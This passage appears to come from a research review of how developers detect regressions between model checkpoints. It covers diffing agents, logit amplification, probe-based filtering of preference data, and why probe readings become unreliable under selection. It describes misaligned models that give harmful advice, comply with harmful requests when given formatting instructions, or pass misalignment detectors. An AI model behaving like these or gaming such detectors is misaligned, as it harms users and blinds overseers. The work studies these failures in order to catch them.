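The risky-finance model is a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on reckless financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. Its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, but only the language-model method reported this. Counting tokens would have found it too. The language-model method also reported that the fine-tuned model invented facts. The SAE method found a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies in business and finance, which is closer to the training data.

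The hidden-gender model is a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this trait and instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repeated phrases.

To find out why, the team first confirmed that the model does show the trait on questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". They then had Claude rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts and found only 57 likely to elicit it. Each model answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, and both assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable. It classified two answers differently even though both contained the phrase "especially for women".

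The prompts therefore explain most of the failure, since the trait hardly appeared in the text that either method analyzed. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this. A probe for the user's assumed gender might detect the trait even when the answer gives no sign of it, but someone would first have to think of probing for gender.

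The third pair, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, comes closest to a release decision. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and a direct count showed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had documented these changes before.

On this pair, hypotheses from the language-model method averaged 63% accuracy, and those from the SAE method averaged 72%. On the two fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87%. Ordinary updates seem to produce subtler differences than deliberate narrow fine-tuning, so the results from planted traits probably overstate how well these methods work on real candidates.

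The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. The language-model hypotheses averaged 3.8 to 4.3 on the five-point scale, and the SAE hypotheses averaged 2.4 to 3.5. For the Gemini preview, the language-model method identified the use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. A developer can act on either, but another SAE hypothesis, "more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions", takes some work to interpret.

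### Why an earlier comparison favoured SAEs

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same reader model, and their SAE hypotheses described larger differences between models than hypotheses from two language-model baselines, which used two to eight times as many tokens. In one comparison, the SAE method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

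The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

- **Models.** Jiang and colleagues mostly compared one model with nine others at once, and it was there that the SAE hypotheses held up better under checking. Where they compared only two sets of answers, about the same share of hypotheses held up for each method.
- **Measure.** They scored the difference in how often a behaviour appeared, which mixes frequency with accuracy.
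- **Test data.** Their judge checked the answers from the datasets under comparison, whereas Kempf and colleagues used new prompts.
- **Methods.** Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model baseline, gave the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, and raised the number of SAE hypotheses from 10 to 40.

The number of tokens saved depends on how many models a developer compares. Jiang and colleagues process each model's answers once and reuse the resulting features, whereas the language-model method has to process the answers again for each pair of models. Comparing ten checkpoints involves 45 pairs but only ten sets of features. For a single candidate and its predecessor, this advantage mostly disappears.

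### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a behaviour that few of them bring out, as the hidden-gender model showed. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* addresses this with an agent, a language model that investigates the two models by writing its own prompts. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. It is told to assume that the models are identical, look for a systematic difference, try to disprove any it finds, and report no difference if none holds up. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

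The agent compared Gemini 3 Flash with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and found both an improvement and a regression. The newer model reliably wrote text of an exact requested length, which the older one often failed to do. The regression was a loss of variety that few benchmarks would test for. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, the newer model wrote only about men and kept reusing the name "Elias Thorne", while the older model varied the character's gender and name.

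To measure false alarms, the team gave the agent two identical models, for which the only correct report is "no difference". They describe the false positive rate as low but not zero, and expect it to fall further if a separate agent checks each finding. If the rate were 5% per run, 50 runs on identical models would still produce two or three false findings on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. A developer should therefore repeat the test on fresh samples before acting on a finding.

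The team also planted behaviours with known triggers, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was better at finding the behaviours than their triggers, although in the French example it placed the switch at a prompt length of around 175 to 180 characters.

An agent that could compare the altered model with the unaltered one scored higher than a near-identical agent that saw only the altered model in almost every combination of behaviour and trigger. The researchers planted subtler changes for this test, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or a different indentation style in Python code. In one case, the altered model switched its indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The comparing agent noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals. The single-model agent reported that the model kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may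 well be true but was unrelated to the planted change.

The agent failed on the hidden-gender model too. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short, unformatted answers and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical situations. Spot checks suggested these differences were real. Google DeepMind blames the test model because its fine-tuning changed more than intended. A reader commented on the post that the training examples were themselves short and plain, and suggested training such a model on its own answers to avoid unintended changes.

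The agent's design may also have contributed. Each run ends once the agent has confirmed one difference, so repeated runs can end on the same obvious side effect. Giving the agent the findings from earlier runs might direct it to less obvious changes. With real candidates, an update that makes answers shorter could hide a more serious regression in the same way.

The researchers propose using the agents to compare release candidates or successive versions of a model. They call the work a proof of concept and have not yet used the agents to find and fix an alignment problem in a real model.

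### Amplifying the change between two checkpoints

Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to find behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes making such behaviour more common by exaggerating what training changed. At each token, both checkpoints compute their logits (next-token scores). The method replaces them with

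$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. It samples the next token from these scores, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and before training the score for refusing is 10 higher. It then complies about once in 22,000 attempts. If training reduces the lead to 9.5, it complies about once in 13,000, a change that hardly any test would detect. With $\alpha = 10$, the lead becomes $9.5 - 10 \times 0.5 = 4.5$, and the model complies about once in 91 attempts. (These numbers are invented.)

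Aranguri and McGrath tested their method on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using one prompt that asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Before this training stage, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of the stage, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the stage, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Without amplification, the compliance rate reached one in 300 only after 30% of the stage.

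The experiment used $\alpha = 20$, which changes the logits 21 times as much as the first 5% of the training stage did. If the logits changed in proportion to training, the full stage would change them 20 times as much, so amplification would roughly extrapolate to the end of the stage. The actual changes can't have been exactly proportional, since the amplified model complied about four times as often as the finished one.

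An early warning like this would help in deciding whether to stop a run, but the result covers only one small model and one fairly mild request. It also doesn't show how often amplification predicts a behaviour that never appears in the finished model. That could happen because training can change direction, or because a large enough $\alpha$ makes any model incoherent.

Amplification also detected small amounts of bad training data. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples for a Llama model contained bad medical advice, one answer in 10,000 to a question about an unhappy marriage was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a developer would need about 90 amplified answers instead of 30,000 ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was similarly sensitive, so developers may be able to get the same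 kind of warning from logits, without an SAE.

Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to work back to the true rate. Their usual case is a model fine-tuned to make a known failure rarer, so they reverse the fine-tuning's change to make the failure common:

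1. Define a scale on which −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the original, and larger numbers move further away from the fine-tuned one.
2. Sample from several points on the scale, without labels, to choose a point $\alpha^*$ where failures should be common but far from universal.
3. Label up to about 1,000 answers at that point. This gives the failure rate $P^*$. The token probabilities of the failed answers give $s$, the slope of the logarithm of the rate.
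4. Extrapolate to any point $\beta$ on the scale:

$$P(\beta) = P^* \, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\,s} .$$

In one test, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at $\alpha^* = 4.5$. If the slope were 2 (an invented value), the original model would fail about 15 times in a million and the fine-tuned model about twice in a million. A second estimate uses the same labelled answers but reweights each failure by how likely the target model is to produce it.

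Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Estimates this imprecise can't rank two similar candidates, but they could easily distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues measure a failure that someone has already defined, so their method complements a search for unknown differences.

Both techniques require the full token probabilities of two checkpoints that divide text into the same tokens. A developer has these probabilities, but an outside tester who can only request answers usually doesn't. The logits behind them are also outputs, but they contain much more information than the text a model writes.

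Logits alone are not enough to find the same regressions. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' probabilities differed most, and sampled 20 short continuations from each version at those points. They found mainly formatting differences, such as headings in place of bold text.

### What a fair test would need

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, comes closest to testing internal access. They took 33 fine-tuned models and asked a GPT-5 agent to work out what each had learned. One version of the agent saw only the original and fine-tuned models' answers to its queries. The other also received the average difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of random web text. The researchers translated this difference into related words and used it to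 steer the fine-tuned model.

The agent with activation differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models with at most five queries, while the agent without them did so in 39% with up to 50. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal more than a modest number of written answers do, at least after narrow fine-tuning.

The advantage shrank when the training data was more varied. Once the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for naming the broad topic. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Most release candidates are trained on varied data, so the 91% figure is probably a poor guide to them.

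The agent without activations also lacked the models' logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tested logits in *Diff Mining*. They ran both models over ordinary web text, found the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most at each position, and counted how often each token appeared. They gave a list of the most frequent tokens to the same kind of agent. The agent did better with this list than with activation differences, both when the training data contained no unrelated text and when it contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

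Much of what the activation differences revealed could therefore also be learned from outputs. Logits are computed from the last layer's activations, so those activations contain at least as much information as the logits. In practice, what matters is which is easier to interpret. An internal method more thorough than an average over five tokens might still do better than comparing outputs.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. But the researchers already knew the beliefs. A developer who saw only "chocolate" would have a topic to investigate but wouldn't yet know what was wrong with the model.

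A fair test needs pairs of checkpoints with known regressions, produced by realistic mixtures of training data. Some regressions should be obvious in ordinary answers and others should appear rarely. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, adds that test models must not reveal those behaviours when asked. The training recipe should also vary, because it can affect the results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), retraining one test model to be more capable and natural raised an activation-reading tool's accuracy on it from 0.56 to 0.76. The test also needs pairs with harmless fine-tuning as controls.

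The same agent should examine these pairs with three kinds of access: written answers, logits, and the candidates' own activations and weights. Using a reader SAE counts as access to written answers. Each method should have the same total budget, including the compute for training any SAE or crosscoder. Even the internal methods have not been compared with each other this way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers had never compared weight-based with activation-based diffing, and that the two have no common scoring system.

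Researchers should score each method by the share of planted regressions it finds, with both methods set to the same false alarm rate. Kempf and colleagues measured accuracy and frequency only for the differences a method reports, so a method could score well on both and still miss most regressions. They also had only two planted regressions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that finds 60% of regressions and one that finds 80%, researchers would need about 80 planted regressions per method, or fewer if they test both methods on the same ones.

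The agent should also work with outputs and internals together, to show how many extra regressions the internal evidence catches.

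## Filtering training data with probes and retraining

A developer who finds a regression can choose another checkpoint, or can look for the training examples that caused the fault, remove or correct them, and train again. Retraining produces a new candidate that may be better than any existing one. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri did this for a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted.

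### A fault that appeared during DPO

The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B and the DPO checkpoint trained from it both refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ends with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still always refuses, but the DPO checkpoint complies in 95% of attempts. Other formatting instructions also have this effect, and it is stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. A developer with only these two checkpoints would have to choose between the safer one and the one with the benefits of DPO.

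Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault to its training data as follows:

1. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when the instruction was present.
2. They ran the SFT checkpoint over both checkpoints' answers to each request and averaged the activations over each answer. They subtracted the average for the SFT answer from the average for the DPO answer. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe.
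3. They did the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, taking the accepted answer minus the rejected one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.
5. They removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

If $\bar h(x, y)$ is the SFT checkpoint's average activation over answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the score of a pair with accepted answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ is

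$$\cos\big(p,\; \bar h(x, y^+) - \bar h(x, y^-)\big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[\bar h(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar h(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big].$$

This probe is a direction computed from averages rather than a fitted predictor. Because the same checkpoint processes all the answers, a difference between two activations reflects a difference in the text, not a change in the model.

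In the five highest-ranked pairs, the user requested crude, sexual or mocking text, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round. Steering the SFT checkpoint with the probe made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction. The probe's direction therefore seems to capture this fault and not just a general willingness to comply.

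### Results of retraining

The test used 120 real harmful requests, each with a formatting instruction, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each retrained model answered every request 100 times, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The table compares the results with those of a model retrained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other tests |
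|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No clear loss in mathematics or instruction following, slightly more needless refusals |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly worse mathematics, slightly more needless refusals |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Swapping probably works better than removal because it trains the model to refuse those prompts, whereas removal only avoids training it to comply. The original labels came from GPT-4o, which scored several models' answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer was labelled as accepted, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest.

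The 84% result is not directly comparable with the other two. Twenty models wrote the answers, and the researchers dropped every pair in which either answer came from one of the four worst. If all twenty contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs. The researchers tried four ways of picking the worst models, and each gave a different set. The set whose removal gave the best result came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 differences separately and kept the highest similarity. Since the 84% is the best of several results on the same test prompts, it may be somewhat inflated.

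Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. One ranked pairs by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two answers. The other ranked pairs by how closely their gradients (the weight changes that training on them would produce) matched those of examples of the harmful behaviour. The probe did best of the three when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both other rankings did better than the probe when they removed the fewest pairs.

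### Cost, and who found the fault

Scoring all the pairs with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost roughly $30, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language-model judge. These figures exclude the work of building the probe. As described, the search for the 150 requests required sampling and marking about 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests, two checkpoints, with and without the instruction, 100 times each). Marking them would cost about $2,100 at the judge's price per answer, though a smaller search might have been enough. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't need them.

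The probe has a clearer advantage when a developer wants to trace several faults in the same dataset. The differences for the 378,000 pairs don't depend on the fault, so a developer can store them and compare them with each new probe using very little compute. A judge would have to read the whole dataset again for each new fault.

The researchers noticed the fault in prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and built the probe afterwards, so the probe also played no part in discovering it. They did test a way to search for unknown faults, which was to compute the similarity between many ordinary test prompts and many training pairs and then look for clusters. One cluster showed that DPO had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They don't claim that this search would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

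Tracing a fault this way requires the training pairs and the checkpoints from before and after training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says Goodfire's later work on its OLMo 3 data was possible because the institute publishes all of these.

### Predicting a dataset's effect before training

Xiao and Aranguri needed a trained model with a fault before they could build their probe, but *projection difference* needs only the original model and a trait to watch for. It uses a direction called a persona vector, which Lambert describes. Researchers build this vector from contrasting system prompts, as Nghiem and colleagues did for their trait directions, but average the activations over the model's answers instead of taking them at the end of the prompt.

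To score a training example, the developer has the model write its own answer $y'$ to the example's prompt $x$, and compares this with the training answer $y$ along the persona vector $v$:

$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the answer. Suppose activations have two numbers and the sycophancy vector is (1, 0). If the training answer gives (3, 1) and the model's own answer (1, 2), the difference is 2, so training on this example should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer already gives (3, 2), the difference is 0. The training answer is just as flattering as before, but it teaches the model nothing new in this respect. The average over a dataset indicates which way the whole dataset would push the model, and the individual scores show which examples to remove. According to Lambert, this can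 catch examples that ordinary language-model content filters miss.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this score relates to a more expensive method. An *influence function* estimates how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z) .$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example $z$ with respect to the weights $\theta$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Researchers often measure $\phi$ by the probability of one particular answer, but this can favour training examples that merely share words with that answer. Concept Influence instead sets $\phi$ to the model's activation along a direction such as a persona vector. Kowal and colleagues derive projection difference from Concept Influence with two main simplifications,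 ignoring the curvature and assuming that a weight change affects the activations on the training prompt and the test prompt in the same way.

To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a judge score the models for traits such as "evil". Concept Influence did best on every dataset. Projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions, but was unreliable on mathematics. The second simplification may explain this, because a weight change is less likely to have the same effect on two prompts that have little in common.

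The simpler scores are much faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. Projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own answers. The *vector filter* leaves out those answers and computes only $v \cdot a(x, y)$, which took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data.

The vector filter did well on real data, however. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. Part of this improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the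 amount of training.

### Describing what preference data teaches

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to look for effects on traits that nobody had chosen in advance. They trained the SAE on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and grouped features that tend to be active together. Within each part of Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, they measured how much more active each group was in accepted answers than in rejected ones. They then ran DPO and checked which groups had become more active in the model's answers.

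The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For particular types of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because many of these types make up only about 0.1% of the data. The 90% is less surprising given that DPO is supposed to move a model towards the accepted answers, and that the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same SAE, on prompts from the same dataset.

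The individual findings are more useful to a developer. Many accepted answers complied with harmful requests framed as fiction, and DPO did make the models refuse fewer harmful requests. It also taught Llama to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, to add invented links to answers on sensitive topics, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Few developers would have a test for the last behavior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which also promotes a product based on the method, argues that features directly measure what training will teach, whereas a language model reading the data would have to guess. It reports no test of this claim.

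Finding a problem in the data did not always lead to a fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried several interventions on four behaviours tied to particular types of prompt, and only the invented links became significantly rarer. Filtering out the fan-fiction examples did not stop DPO from encouraging the behaviour, perhaps because the earlier SFT data contained many more of them. For harmful requests in general, *reward shaping* worked better than filtering. It keeps the data but subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward, so training no longer favours an answer for expressing that concept. A larger multiple can push the model in the opposite direction, whereas filtering can only remove the data's effect.

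A developer can also describe preference data without using the candidate model's activations. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into a vector with an OpenAI text-embedding model, subtracted the vectors of the two answers in each pair, and trained an SAE on the differences. Each SAE had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. They used a language model to describe each feature, and estimated its effect on people's choices with a regression that controlled for answer length. Across seven datasets, the features predicted which answer people preferred with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model, whose predictions come without explanations.

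In one of these datasets, votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. The labels had rewarded compliance with harmful requests, a fault similar to the one in OLMo 2, and the remedy was similar too, but here the text of the answers was enough to find the fault. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses an SAE on a reward model's activations to find and remove misleading preference pairs.

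### Comparison with a judge that reads the text

The gradient, projection and probe rankings all use a model's internals, so comparing them with each other doesn't show whether internals are necessary. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, included a language-model judge in their comparison. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most harmful.

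| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge did best, but the probe did almost as well and cost much less. The method based on activation shifts, a variant of Goodfire's, removed slightly less of the bad advice than the gradient method, but it halved the remaining misalignment. This suggests that some bad examples do more damage than others.

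In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on career advice that was all bad, with 12 runs for each condition. About 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth that a gradient method rated most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, made no significant difference.

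When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, and filtering with it worked about as well as filtering by influence. Internal evidence therefore seems to add most when all the examples look equally bad, but even then it reduced misalignment by only about five points. The influence scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer would have to recompute them for each new base model, whereas a judge's ratings can be reused.

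### Behaviour that filtering does not remove

In Rosser and Lee's main experiment, on ordinary SFT data, neither kind of method did well. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with a small LoRA on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour they ranked the examples with a probe, activation shifts, gradients and a judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained words like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Even deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't change the share of answers with bold text.

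The most likely explanation is that the model already had most of these behaviours before SFT. OLMo 3's earlier training includes a stage with instruction and reasoning data, and SFT may just make the model act as an assistant more consistently, which brings out the associated habits. All the behaviours except refusal also appeared after training only on coding problems, which supports this explanation. The judge may have failed for another reason. Its prompt told it to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference, so it may have given low ratings to examples that showed the behaviour openly, though this wouldn't explain why the probe failed too.

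The experiment used about 1% of the full SFT data, and only about half of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, so full-scale training could give different results. Still, the experiment limits what we can conclude from Goodfire's success with OLMo 2, because the fault there was a loss of refusals, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could also filter out. Preference pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies teach this behaviour unusually directly.

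Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than any of the ranking methods. Before retraining, a developer can check whether the earlier model already had the behaviour. Rosser and Lee did this by starting that model's reasoning with "Okay", which made it act more like an assistant. For several behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the SFT model, so removing SFT examples was unlikely to help. It made no difference to refusal. The check can suggest that filtering won't help, but it can't show that filtering will work. Telling users that their feelings are valid did seem to come from SFT, and filtering still failed to remove it.

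## How selection and further training make probe readings unreliable

Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to choose which training pairs to remove, then judged the retrained models by the answers the models gave. Another reading from the same probe would have been weaker evidence, because they had already used it to select the training data. A probe that was accurate at first can become unreliable if training changes the model, if the prompts put the model in a state unlike those in the probe's training data, or if someone chooses or trains the candidates to score well on the probe.

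### When the model has changed

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests probes on checkpoints from one run of reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt lists pairs of words, adds some filler and then asks for the partner of one word. The probe reads the correct partner from the activations at the last token. The accuracy of a probe fitted only to the starting model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% over the run, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Refitting therefore avoided about half of the loss. The experiment can't show whether the rest reflects lost information or information that a linear probe can no longer read.

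This kind of error grows with training, so a developer who ranked checkpoints with the original probe would underrate the later ones. The LoRA probe that Liu and colleagues tested similarly became less accurate on later checkpoints.

Not every update has this effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite work by Duan in which fine-tuning made old probes stale but quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) did not. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that directions for four traits, including sycophancy and "evil", remained informative across checkpoints and post-training stages.

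Moving a probe to a different model is harder. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) did this without labelled examples from the new model, by matching the two models' activations on unlabelled text. Averaging probes from several source models closed 38% to 46% of the gaps that remained.

### When the context has changed

A probe can also fail on the model it was fitted to. A *persona* is a character that a model adopts, usually in response to a prompt. Researchers normally extract trait directions while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, extracted them again under other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. These differences also corresponded to differences in how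 well probes worked and in what steering did.

Suppose the direction for a trait under some persona has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction in the default assistant. A shift of size 1 along the new direction then registers as only 0.6 on the old probe, and an alarm set at 0.7 stays silent. (These numbers are invented.)

This matters for screening because a harmful candidate's persona may have changed. Wang and colleagues explained emergent misalignment as a strengthening of toxic characters learned in pretraining. A probe calibrated on the well-behaved assistant could therefore be least accurate on the models it is meant to detect. However, the ICML study changed personas with prompts, and fine-tuning may not affect the directions in the same way.

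Some directions carry over from one persona to another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a direction to the default assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer six personas. On average, the chance that a persona chose the steered task rose from about 5% to about 95% as the steering went from strongly against the task to strongly for it. On open-ended prompts, though, steering with the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A high reading might then mean something like "in character", and whether that is a good sign depends on the persona.

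As a precaution, a developer can measure the persona as well as the trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for many character types and found a main axis that indicates how close a model is to its default persona. A developer could measure where each candidate falls on this axis and trust its trait readings less when it is far from the models used for calibration. A developer can also fit the probe on prompts that cover several personas.

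### Choosing the best of N

Even if the model and context suit the probe, picking the candidate with the best reading inflates the winner's score, just as picking by score on test questions does. But choosing the best of $N$ random candidates makes any type of model at most $N$ times as likely to be selected as in a single random draw. To see why, let $u$ be a candidate's position in the ranking of all possible candidates by probe score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so the best of $N$ has probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is never more than $N$. If one candidate in 1,000 has a serious fault that the probe rates as excellent, the chance of selecting such a model as the best of 20 is therefore at most 2%.

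The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* summarises the whole shift. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, taken over the new distribution:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N} .$$

For $N = 20$ this is about 2.05 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. For $N = 200$ it is only 4.3. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the shift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is. They studied choices among a language model's answers, but the argument requires only independent draws and a score, so it also applies to choices among models.

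Training has no such built-in limit and can reach models that millions of random runs would never produce. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. How far the model moves then depends on how they weigh the penalty against the reward, as the comparison in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates.

The AI Alignment Forum essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models would pass. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, after five or six runs on average. If the developer instead makes the test part of the training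 objective, and a misaligned model can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

The benefit of discarding models that fail a test depends on how well the test distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones and on how often training produces an aligned model. If only 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. In the original example, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

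A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that real runs are not independent. The same people plan them using similar data and methods, so a failure is evidence that the next run will fail too. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's runs are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, but the test's errors are independent. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one earlier run failed the test, the chance is 10%, and if two failed, it is about 1%. Developers should therefore report how many candidates they rejected along with the reading for the one they kept.

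The reply also argues that training on a test can sometimes be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} .$$

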